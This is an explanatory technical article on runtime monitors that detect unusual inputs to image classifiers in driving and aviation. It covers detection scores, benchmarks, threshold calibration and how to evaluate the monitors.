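If a cow steps onto the road, a car may have to brake before a batch of images is complete, so the monitor has to evaluate each image by itself. It scores how unusual the image or the network's response to it is, and rejects the image if the score is beyond a threshold.

### Six scores

Suppose a network classifies photographs as pedestrian, cyclist or car. Its last layer calculates a number for each class, called a logit, and the network picks the class with the largest logit. An ordinary photograph of a pedestrian produces the logits 10, 5 and 3, and a photograph of a cow produces 5, 0 and −2. The network labels both "pedestrian".

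The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The monitor rejects an image if the largest of these numbers is too low. Here both images score 0.992, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Real networks show the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95. Dividing the logits by 3 before applying the softmax made the network less overconfident, and a cut-off of 0.6 then rejected many of the clothing pictures. Dividing by 3 would not help with the cow, since both images would still have the same score, 0.78.

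The energy score is ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), where zⱼ is the logit for class j, and a low score suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The score depends on the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards, so the pedestrian scores 10.0 and the cow 5.0. It fails if an unfamiliar image produces a large logit, and ordinary training doesn't prevent this.

Other scores use the network's internal values, or features, usually from the layer before the logits. Suppose there are two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training images, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The pedestrian has the features (2, 2) and the cow (2, −2). The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far the features h are from their mean μ, allowing for how they normally vary together:

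D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance is 2.1 for the pedestrian and 8.9 for the cow, because the cow's two features have opposite signs, which almost never happens in training. Engineers usually calculate a mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest mean. The method treats each class as a single oval cloud, so if the real cloud is curved or has a gap, the method can accept an image that falls in the empty part.

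The nearest-neighbour distance assumes no particular shape. The monitor stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the closest stored point, or to the k-th closest. If the stored points are (1.8, 2.1), (0.3, 0.1) and (−2, −1.8), the nearest-neighbour distance is 0.2 for the pedestrian and 2.7 for the cow. A monitor that uses this score tends to reject valid images of rare situations, because they have few neighbours, and one bad stored image makes everything near it look normal.

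The box method records the smallest and largest value of each feature in training, adds a small margin, and rejects any image with a feature outside its range. If both features ranged from −3 to 3 in training, the box accepts the cow, although no training image had its combination of values. Engineers can reduce this problem by grouping the training images and building a box for each group. Unlike the other scores, the box can also support a safety proof. Cheng and colleagues explain that engineers can try to prove a safety property of the network's remaining layers for every combination of values inside the box, which is much easier than starting from pixels. The monitor then checks during operation that the proof applies.

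An autoencoder needs no access to the monitored model. The score is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. If four pixels of the cow have brightness values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the autoencoder returns 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.09. The autoencoder must compress enough to reconstruct the cow poorly, but not so much that it blurs ordinary pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues add that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an image the autoencoder reconstructs well may still be hard for the model.

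| Score | Pedestrian | Cow | Access needed | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.992 | 0.992 | output probabilities | almost none |
| Energy | 10.0 | 5.0 | logits | almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1 | 8.9 | features, training images, usually labels | a matrix multiplication |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.2 | 2.7 | features, training images | a search through the stored examples |
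| Box | accepted | accepted | features, training images | two comparisons per feature |
| Reconstruction error | 0.0025 | 0.09 | training images only | running a second network |

These numbers are invented to show how the calculations differ and can't be used to judge which score works best. With 1,000 features, the Mahalanobis distance takes about a million multiplications, while an exact search through a million stored examples takes about a billion. If a supplier's product returns only the final label, engineers can use only one of the six scores, the reconstruction error.

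### Benchmarks with unfamiliar objects

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of normal images, then report what share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts. A detector that rejected 5 percent of all images at random would wrongly accept 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

ImageNet-1k is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched its validation set for images that belong to none of those classes, such as a photograph of a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". They kept an image only if the annotators agreed on what it really showed, which left 655 images of 522 kinds of object. They then tested 21 detectors on these images with each of eight classifiers. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that detectors missed with three of the classifiers.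 ResNet50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the other two were first trained on much larger collections.

| Detector | ResNet50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.8% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 91.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

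The last detector scales every feature vector to the same length and subtracts the distance to the mean of all classes combined. Its 64.4 percent was the best result among the 168 combinations. On the same network, the plain Mahalanobis distance was barely better than random rejection, so engineers need to test a detector on their own model before choosing it. The comparison included no autoencoder or box method.

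The difficulty of the test images matters even more than the detector. With EVA02-L, the best detector for each collection missed 1.2 percent of a set of plants, 16.9 percent of NINCO (a carefully checked set of unfamiliar objects), and 65.0 percent of the new images. Some older test sets contain familiar objects by mistake, which makes detectors look worse than they are. In one such set, Species, the share missed fell from 40.2 percent to 15.1 percent on a sample without familiar objects.

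Rozumnyi and colleagues' images are unusually hard because people had mistaken each of them for a familiar class. They are more like a shop mannequin beside the road than a cow. With 655 images, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, but this is small compared with the differences between collections.

Vision-language models offer another way to detect unfamiliar objects. These models learn from pictures with captions and classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Engineers can add negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes, and calculate

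score = similarity to known names / (similarity to known names + similarity to negative labels).

If an image has a total similarity of 6 to the known names and 4 to the negative labels, its score is 0.6. A low score leads to rejection. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists of negative labels on eight such models.

| Negative labels | Average share missed |
|---|---|
| None (best other score) | 77.8% |
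| Words from a general dictionary database | 74.6% |
| Near relatives of each known class, written by a language model | 58.6% |
| The true names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% |

The last row is a limit, not a usable method, because nobody knows the names in advance. It shows that the models can distinguish these objects and that the hard part is writing the list. The list also has to suit the task. On the set of plants, the miss rate was 1.2 percent with the dictionary words and 40.4 percent with the near relatives. A team building a pedestrian detector could list mannequins, statues and posters, but only if it thought of them.

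Models pretrained only on images can do better than vision-language models on fine distinctions. In one test in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a method using nearest-neighbour distances in the features of DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, missed 17 percent of unfamiliar images, while a method based on the vision-language model CLIP missed 30 percent.

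The choice of detector may matter less as pretrained models improve. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two detectors that don't use labels: a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean for all classes, and a more complex method that trains a small extra network on the features. The gap between them almost disappeared with the largest models, for both images and text. The complex method adds only 5.4 milliseconds when a language model with 4 billion parameters processes a prompt. But DINOv3-7B is larger than any of the image models in that comparison, and with it, one version of the Mahalanobis distance missed 64.4 percent of Rozumnyi and colleagues' harder images while another missed 93.0 percent. Engineers should therefore not count on the convergence beyond the two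 detectors and the tasks tested.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for vision-language detectors. Changing the set of normal images changed which of five detectors performed best in 7 of 13 comparisons. Dictionary-based negative labels failed on collections of small images such as CIFAR. The Mahalanobis distance worked well when each class formed a compact cluster, but poorly on the much broader ImageNet.

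### Familiar objects in changed conditions

A pedestrian in fog differs from a cow because "pedestrian" is one of the network's classes. *COOkeD* (2025) states the usual convention that such images count as normal because the classifier should be able to handle them, so rejecting them lowers a detector's score. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a monitor should flag changed conditions because the network's output may be unreliable. The same detector can therefore score well in one study and badly in another.

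*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 methods, followed the usual convention and added images in changed conditions to the normal set, which caused serious difficulty for all the methods. The ranking of the methods changes too. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ASH, which removes most of the small values in a late layer before calculating the energy, did best among the related methods in this kind of test. But on Rozumnyi and colleagues' unfamiliar objects, a version of ASH was the worst or second-worst of 21 detectors on seven of the eight classifiers. The classifier may explain part of this, since ASH ranked in the middle on ResNet50.

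Detectors have had modest success when the aim is instead to detect the changed conditions. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that detectors designed for unfamiliar objects performed poorly on small changes to ImageNet images. On larger changes, most had an AUROC of 74 to 76 percent. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unusual image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

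Engineers should decide how the monitor must respond to fog before they consult any ranking of detectors. They need a detector that ignores light fog if the network still finds pedestrians in it, but responds to dense fog if the network fails there. A score based only on how unusual an input is cannot distinguish these cases, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to the whole approach.

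### When detection is possible at all

No algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unusual input from normal examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* by considering a set of possible situations, each with its own distributions of normal and unusual inputs. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm's average error approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation as the number of training examples grows.

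Detection is not learnable if normal and unusual inputs can overlap without restriction, because the best decision in the overlap depends on how common the unusual inputs are, and the training data contain none of them. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap, and concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Even when normal and unusual inputs never overlap, a program may be unable to learn to tell them apart. Suppose the normal inputs are all the numbers from 0 to 1 except one, and the unusual input is the missing number. However many normal numbers the program receives, it cannot work out which one is missing. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used sets of this form to disprove an earlier conjecture that detection is learnable whenever the family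 of possible boundaries is simple enough.

They also identified assumptions that make detection learnable:

- Every unusual input is more than a known distance τ from every normal one. The program can then accept anything within τ of a training example, which is a nearest-neighbour detector.
- Normal and unusual inputs do not overlap, and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly, within known limits.
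- They do not overlap, the normal inputs fill a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, and their distribution has a density. The program can then accept everything that lies between training examples.

In the first two cases, engineers can also calculate in advance how many examples are enough, if the normal inputs occupy a region of limited size. If that region extends ten times the distance τ in each direction, covering it takes at least dozens of examples in two dimensions and billions in ten. The assumption about τ is plausible for a cow but not for a mannequin, and engineers cannot check it without examples of the unusual inputs.

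### Why strange images can have high likelihood

An alternative is to train a generative model to learn the probability density of normal images, and reject images with a low density, or likelihood. This can fail badly. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes a finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

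The explanation is that a region of high density can still have low probability if it is small enough. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image independently follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest when every number is 0, which would be a plain grey image. But almost all images drawn from this distribution lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from that point. The grey image's density is about e^1,536 times that of a typical image, yet the model would practically never generate an image near it, because the region around it is so small.

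Real images can show the same effect, even though their pixel values are not independent. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that simple images can lie in regions of very high density that contain almost no probability. They combine the likelihood with an estimate of how many directions an image can vary in locally, and report that this performs as well as or better than other methods that use the same generative models.

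*Resultant* (2024) describes an analysis that splits the average log-likelihood of a set of images into two parts:

average log-likelihood = −(distance from the model's distribution) − (entropy of the images)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and entropy measures how varied the images are. Suppose normal images have a distance of 0 and an entropy of 2,000. Their average log-likelihood is then −2,000. Simple, unfamiliar images with a distance of 500 and an entropy of 1,000 average −1,500, so the model assigns them a higher likelihood than the normal images.

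*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) counters this by distorting each image before the model processes it, with stronger distortion for images less similar to stored normal examples. This restores the expected order of likelihoods. It does so even when the model receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that the improvement comes mostly from the comparison with stored examples.

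### Setting the threshold

Every score needs a threshold, and a rule of thumb can be far off. If a score follows a normal distribution, 99.7 percent of ordinary inputs lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Cheng and colleagues recommend replacing this assumption with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees only that 89 percent of inputs lie within three standard deviations, and guaranteeing 99.7 percent requires about 18.

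Conformal calibration avoids both problems by using the ranks of the scores, as in the monitor for language models that Schirmer and colleagues tested. Engineers collect n normal inputs that they did not use for training and calculate a score for each, with higher scores for stranger inputs. If they are willing to reject a share α of normal inputs, they set the threshold at the score with rank

(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

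counting from the smallest, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) sets out. With 999 inputs and a tolerated rate of 1 percent, this is the 990th score. The monitor then rejects a new normal input only if its score takes one of the top ten of the 1,000 possible ranks, which has a probability of 1 percent. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a lower bound as well, which implies that the rate is never more than 1/(n + 1) below the chosen one if no two scores are equal.

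This guarantee holds only on average. With 999 inputs, the actual rate will be between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent for 95 percent of calibration sets. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a stricter version. To keep the rate below 1 percent with 90 percent probability, engineers using that version would take the 994th score instead of the 990th.

A 1 percent limit on false rejections is also much too high for a camera, because at ten images a second it allows 360 an hour. Allowing one an hour means a rate of 1 in 36,000, which requires at least 35,999 calibration images. These images must also be exchangeable with the new ones, and successive video frames are not. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this in a robot by calibrating on one high score from each recorded run, so that only the runs, and not the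 moments within them, have to be exchangeable.

The guarantee limits how often the monitor rejects normal inputs, but not how many unusual inputs it accepts. With its threshold set to accept 95 percent of normal images, the best detector on Rozumnyi and colleagues' images still missed 64.4 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Lowering the false-rejection rate makes a detector miss more of them. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms often means detecting fewer real outliers.

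Unusual images in the calibration set also raise the threshold. If 10 of the 999 images are unnoticed outliers with the highest scores, the 990th score belongs to one of them. The monitor would then reject hardly any normal images, and it would accept any outlier that scored lower than that one.

### Monitors trained on the model's errors

Engineers can instead train a monitor to predict when the model will be wrong, but errors are often too rare to learn from. A classifier that is 98 percent accurate makes only about 82 errors on 4,110 test images. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) produce more errors by degrading the images until the model fails.

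They used 4,110 small photographs of German speed-limit signs and a classifier with 98 percent accuracy. To imitate fog, they mixed each pixel x with a haze colour C:

new pixel = (1 − ε)x + εC

With ε = 0.4, a pixel of brightness 100 and a haze of brightness 200 give 140. They combined five levels of haze with five levels of blur to make 25 versions of the whole dataset, 102,750 images in total. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and gave every image in that version the same label.

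| Accuracy on the version | Label | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent or more | drive normally | 15 |
| 40 to 70 percent | limit the speed | 7 |
| below 40 percent | stop, or hand over to a person | 3 |

Finally, they trained a second network to predict the label from the image. It was right 92 percent of the time, whereas a monitor that always output "drive normally" would have been right 60 percent of the time.

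This approach has practical advantages over the unsupervised scores. It works with a black-box model because engineers need only the model's outputs during development and only the image during operation. Its labels also correspond to actions, and the monitor can learn to ignore haze that does not affect the classifier.

The 92 percent is probably optimistic. Vardal and colleagues split the degraded images at random, so the training and test data contained different versions of the same photographs and the same 25 combinations of haze and blur. Each label also describes the conditions rather than the individual image. In a version where the classifier is 75 percent accurate, it gets a quarter of the images labelled "drive normally" wrong. A monitor trained on haze and blur also can't be expected to detect a type of sign that is new to the classifier, so the unsupervised scores are still needed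 for that.

Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several high-risk images in a row before warning, because one wrong output may not affect the vehicle and frequent false warnings may lead people to switch the monitor off. At ten images a second, waiting for a third high-risk image delays the warning by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres.

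## Testing the monitor

After choosing a detector and setting its threshold, engineers have to test whether the monitor makes the system safer. Researchers disagree about what counts as a correct alarm. Suppose a network correctly detects a pedestrian in dense fog, but the monitor rejects the image. The alarm is correct if the monitor is meant to flag unusual inputs, but false if it is meant to catch the network's errors.

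### Unusual inputs or model errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should score monitors on how well they detect model errors, because wrong outputs cause the harm and unusual inputs are only a proxy for them. Unusual inputs are also hard to define. Even ordinary test images differ from the training images, so strictly speaking only the training images certainly belong to the training distribution. Errors are much easier to define, and engineers with labelled test data can count them.

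To find out how good the stand-in is, they paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets showed unfamiliar objects, three showed changed conditions (brighter, blurred or pixelated images) and three contained deliberate attacks. They ran two networks on the resulting 27 datasets. Since they knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected exactly those.

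With unfamiliar objects, the perfect detector caught less than 93 percent of the networks' errors in the median case. It caught even fewer under changed conditions or attack, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

The perfect detector misses the network's errors on normal images, so the share of errors it catches depends on the ratio of normal images to unfamiliar objects in the test. Suppose a network gets 7 percent of normal images wrong and, inevitably, every unfamiliar object. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, the detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93 percent. With only 1,000 unfamiliar objects, it catches 1,000 of 1,700, or 59 percent. Unfamiliar objects are probably rarer on the road than in a benchmark, so the experiment may well overstate the share of errors a perfect detector would catch in real driving.

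Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the two ways of scoring ranked them differently. The box method caught the largest share of errors, but it was not clearly better than the others at spotting unusual images. An engineer who relied on a benchmark of unusual images could therefore choose the wrong monitor. They also tried removing training images that the network had misclassified from the box method's reference data, which raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent and barely changed the share of alarms that were correct.

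*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepts the goal of spotting unusual inputs but argues that the same detectors, which are built on a classifier's features or confidence, cannot reliably achieve it. In one test, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', because the network had not been trained to tell the two apart. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

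The dogs count as a failure under both scoring methods, because they are unfamiliar and the network will certainly mislabel them. The methods differ on familiar but ambiguous images, such as a distant animal that could be a cat or a dog. A low confidence score on such an image is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect unusual inputs, but a useful warning if it is meant to detect errors.

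### The case for rejecting inputs the model gets right

Safety engineers have a reason to reject unusual inputs even when the model is right, because nobody has tested how often it is right on them. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the aviation software company Daedalean, explains that a performance guarantee requires both the development data and the inputs in use to come from the operating space that the engineers identified. A few correct outputs outside that space do not restore the guarantee. For example, if a network has handled nine independent foggy images correctly and engineers have no other evidence about fog, its error rate in fog could still be as high as 28 percent at 95 percent confidence.

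This argument justifies a rule about which inputs to accept, but a monitor should still catch errors on familiar inputs. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) suggest requiring that everything the monitor accepts lie inside the specified operating domain, and that the network's error rate on accepted inputs be below a set limit. These requirements do not penalise a monitor for rejecting an answer that happened to be correct in untested conditions.

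A monitor that rejects every input also passes the test. Engineers therefore need to measure both what the monitor prevents and how many correct outputs it rejects.

### Three measures of a monitor

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for evaluating a monitor. In the simplest version, every test input falls into one of four groups, and each measure is the share of all inputs that fall into a particular group.

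| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | safety gain | residual hazard |
| Model is right | availability cost | usable output |

Safety gain (SG) and residual hazard (RH) add up to the model's error rate, which the monitor cannot change. Engineers can calculate the more familiar rates from the three measures, including availability cost (AC):

- share of errors caught = SG / (SG + RH)
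- share of correct outputs rejected = AC / (1 − SG − RH)
- error rate among accepted inputs = RH / (1 − SG − AC)

A monitor that rejects inputs at random is a useful baseline. If it rejects 30 percent of inputs, it catches about 30 percent of the errors, and the error rate among the accepted inputs stays the same. Some real monitors do no better. In one of the paper's experiments, on small photographs with altered brightness, a monitor that used the classifier's features rejected 22.8 percent of the images and caught 22.8 percent of the errors. It had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154.

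Counting every error equally is a simplification. A car that misreads a 30 km/h limit as 20 is in less danger than one that misreads a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit. So in their general form, the measures compare the expected safety and progress of the whole system with and without the monitor. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses the same problem in training by teaching a monitor to predict one dangerous kind of error, failing to detect a person. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) has since used the three measures to benchmark a driving monitor.

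### From single images to accidents

A monitor can perform well on individual images but do much less for the system as a whole. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues showed this with a simulated car in which a pedestrian detector controlled the emergency brake. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera image, for instance with smoke or sun flare. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detected objects had appeared suddenly. If it found a problem, the car stopped.

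| What the researchers scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When scored on individual frames, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and wrongly rejected only 6.5 percent of frames. But about eight of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those accidents. It also cut driving time by 80 percent of the maximum, because the first alarm, true or false, stopped the car for the rest of the run. Eight accidents are too few to estimate the benefit precisely. The simulation also favored the monitor, because the car could stop from one frame to the next.

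In another of their experiments, a false alarm was a hazard. A drone had to choose an emergency landing place from a photograph, and the monitor could veto candidates. If it vetoed all of them, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when scored on candidates. When it was scored on where the drone would land, the safety gain fell to 0.108 and the residual hazard rose to 0.212, because vetoing a good place could leave only worse ones.

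Ferreira and colleagues cite similar evidence from an earlier comparison, in which simulation exposed several safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

### The runway experiment on ordinary images

The runway study by Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to all three kinds of monitor on the same task. The test contained 2,212 synthetic images of runways new to the network. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one that was not there. A detected box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 percent of the area the two covered together, compared with the 50 percent that many studies require.

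By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. The paper also reports that the network found 78.1 percent of the runways, which implies errors on at least 21.9 percent of images. This discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison between monitors.

The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three. All figures are percentages, and the first three columns are shares of all images.

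| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Input distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Conditions and input | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Conditions and behaviour | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
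| Input and behaviour | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors cut missed errors from 20.2 to 10.5 percent of images. They also rejected correct outputs on 31.1 percent of images, or 39 percent of those the network handled correctly. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, since each caught some errors the others missed.

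The last column is less encouraging, because the chance that an accepted output was wrong fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent. The monitors nearly halved the missed errors, but mostly by rejecting 41 percent of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have cut missed errors to 12.0 percent.

Only the model-behaviour monitor was clearly better than chance by itself. It rejected 10.6 percent of images and caught 20 percent of the errors. The input monitor also caught 20 percent of the errors, but it rejected 19 percent of images. Adding the input monitor to the other two barely changed the error rate among accepted images.

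The operating-conditions monitor should be judged more leniently because the test set includes approaches from outside the landing cone, where the aircraft is not supposed to use the system. Rejecting those images is correct under the specification, even when the network finds the runway. These rejections reduce availability in the test, but they would not occur for an aircraft that stayed inside the cone.

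The input monitor rejected 19.1 percent of ordinary test images, which suggests a calibration problem. The monitor checks four image properties. With the paper's example cut-offs of 1 percent at each end of a range, the four checks together should reject at most 8 percent of images that resemble the training data. The rate may have been higher because the training set covered only 22 runways and the new ones looked different.

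### The runway experiment on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the same images in five ways at three levels of severity. The operating-conditions monitor does not examine the image, so it was not part of this test. The table shows how the input monitor performed on a selection of these.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | Images rejected | Errors missed, as a share of errors |
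|---|---|---|---|
| Small Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Large Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Large fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 4% |
| Small frosted blur | 27.2% | 19.6% | 81% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 85% |
| Large frosted blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 30% |

The input monitor reached a residual hazard of zero for six of the 15 combinations, and in all six it rejected at least 99.8 percent of the images. Switching the network off would also have given a residual hazard of zero. Rejecting nearly everything may be the right response to large noise, when the network is wrong on four out of five images. But under small noise, the network was still right on 68 percent of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of them.

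The monitor's rejections tracked changes in the images' appearance much more closely than changes in the network's error rate. Medium frosted blur almost doubled the error rate, but the monitor rejected about as many images as it had without corruption and missed about 85 percent of the errors. This blur apparently changes the four measured properties very little. Fog changes them a great deal, so the monitor rejected nearly every image in large fog, even though the network made fewer errors there than under medium frosted blur.

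The fog result also shows why the choice of target matters. The specified domain excludes fog, so the monitor was right to reject those images under the requirements of Cheng, Wu and colleagues. If we counted only model errors, we would instead fault the monitor for discarding 94 percent of the network's correct outputs.

The model-behaviour monitor performed poorly under large noise. It rejected 13.2 percent of images but caught only 6 percent of the errors, which is worse than random rejection, probably because the network often detected no runway for the monitor to check. It was more useful under medium frosted blur, where adding it to the input monitor raised the share of errors caught from about 15 to 29 percent.

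Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images, because such images are rare in practice. They still conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three categories, so better ones may well do better.

### Thresholds tuned on the answer

Many published results depend on a threshold that the researchers could not have chosen without knowing the threat. A high AUROC, for example, shows that a good threshold exists but not how to find it, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* measured how much this knowledge helps. It combined four detectors with six networks to make 24 monitors and tested each against nine threats. It set every threshold in four ways: with normal images only, with examples of the threat being tested, with examples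 of the other eight threats, and with examples of all nine.

The thresholds worked best when the researchers added only examples of the tested threat. Examples of other threats were a poor substitute. Because a monitor is supposed to protect against unexpected threats, these results suggest that earlier evaluations were too optimistic. For engineers who don't know which threats the system will meet, the researchers recommend using normal images alone.

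The score that engineers optimise also matters. The researchers first used F1, which combines precision, the share of rejected outputs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 116 of 864 cases, this produced a monitor that rejected every test image. If 80 percent of the tuning images are errors, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. A monitor that catches three quarters of the errors with no false alarms has an F1 of only 0.86.

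The study therefore also tried the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts. The g-mean is zero for the monitor that rejects everything and 0.87 for the other. Balancing the tuning data before using F1 also made the problem less common. Balanced F1 led to fewer missed errors and the g-mean to fewer false alarms, so the choice should depend on which kind of mistake is worse for the system.

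### A test procedure

A fair test starts with the threats identified in the safety analysis. Ferreira and colleagues want the test to include all of them, because a monitor that catches errors well under one threat may fail under another. Engineers then hold out whole types of shift for testing. They might, for example, develop the monitor on fog and blur, then test it on glare, snow and unfamiliar objects. Tuning on light fog and testing on dense fog would not be enough, since both change the image in much the same way. Engineers can repeat the test with different types held out to estimate how the monitor will handle unforeseen shifts.

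Real images from outside the domain are hard to get if the system never operates there. Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest collecting them while the same sensors are used for a driver-assistance feature, which people use in all reasonable conditions. Developers could then use the images to test the monitor of a later automated system with a narrower domain.

Before running the test, engineers should fix the threshold, the version of the network and the result that counts as a pass. They need new test data if they change the threshold after seeing the results, and a new test if they retrain the network.

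Continuous recordings are better than shuffled images because they also show the detection delay. The engineers start each shift at a known moment and record how long the monitor takes to respond. An average can hide the dangerous cases. If nine alarms come after one second and one comes after a minute, the average delay is 6.9 seconds. The report should therefore also give the slowest responses and the share of shifts that the monitor never detected.

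Engineers should report false alarms per hour of normal operation. The runway study's model-behaviour monitor rejected correct outputs on 6.6 percent of images, which is about 2,400 an hour at ten images a second. Consecutive rejections often have the same cause, so engineers should also count separate episodes, since each one could make a car brake.

For each type of shift, the results should give the number of images in all four groups of the earlier table. Counting only unusual inputs would hide errors on familiar ones, and a count of errors alone would miss inputs from outside the domain that the monitor accepted. A simple baseline is to reject the same number of images as the monitor does, but at random. The monitor also has to fit within the system's limits on computing time and memory, and the complete system should run the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

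### How many errors the test needs

The number of model errors in the test limits what engineers can prove about missed errors. The calculation is the same as for a failure-free test, with model errors in place of hours. To show at 95 percent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of errors, engineers need n independent errors, all caught, where

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 299.

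If the plan allows the monitor to miss one error, the test needs 473 errors. Images that the network handles correctly do not count towards either number, so testing the monitor takes longer when the network makes fewer errors.

| Network's error rate | Images needed to collect 299 errors, on average |
|---|---|
| 20.2 percent | about 1,500 |
| 2 percent | about 15,000 |
| 0.1 percent | about 300,000 |

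An engineer needs 2,990 errors to get the same assurance for each of ten types of shift. Consecutive frames add little to this count, because when a network misses the same pedestrian in 50 frames, that is closer to one independent error than to 50.

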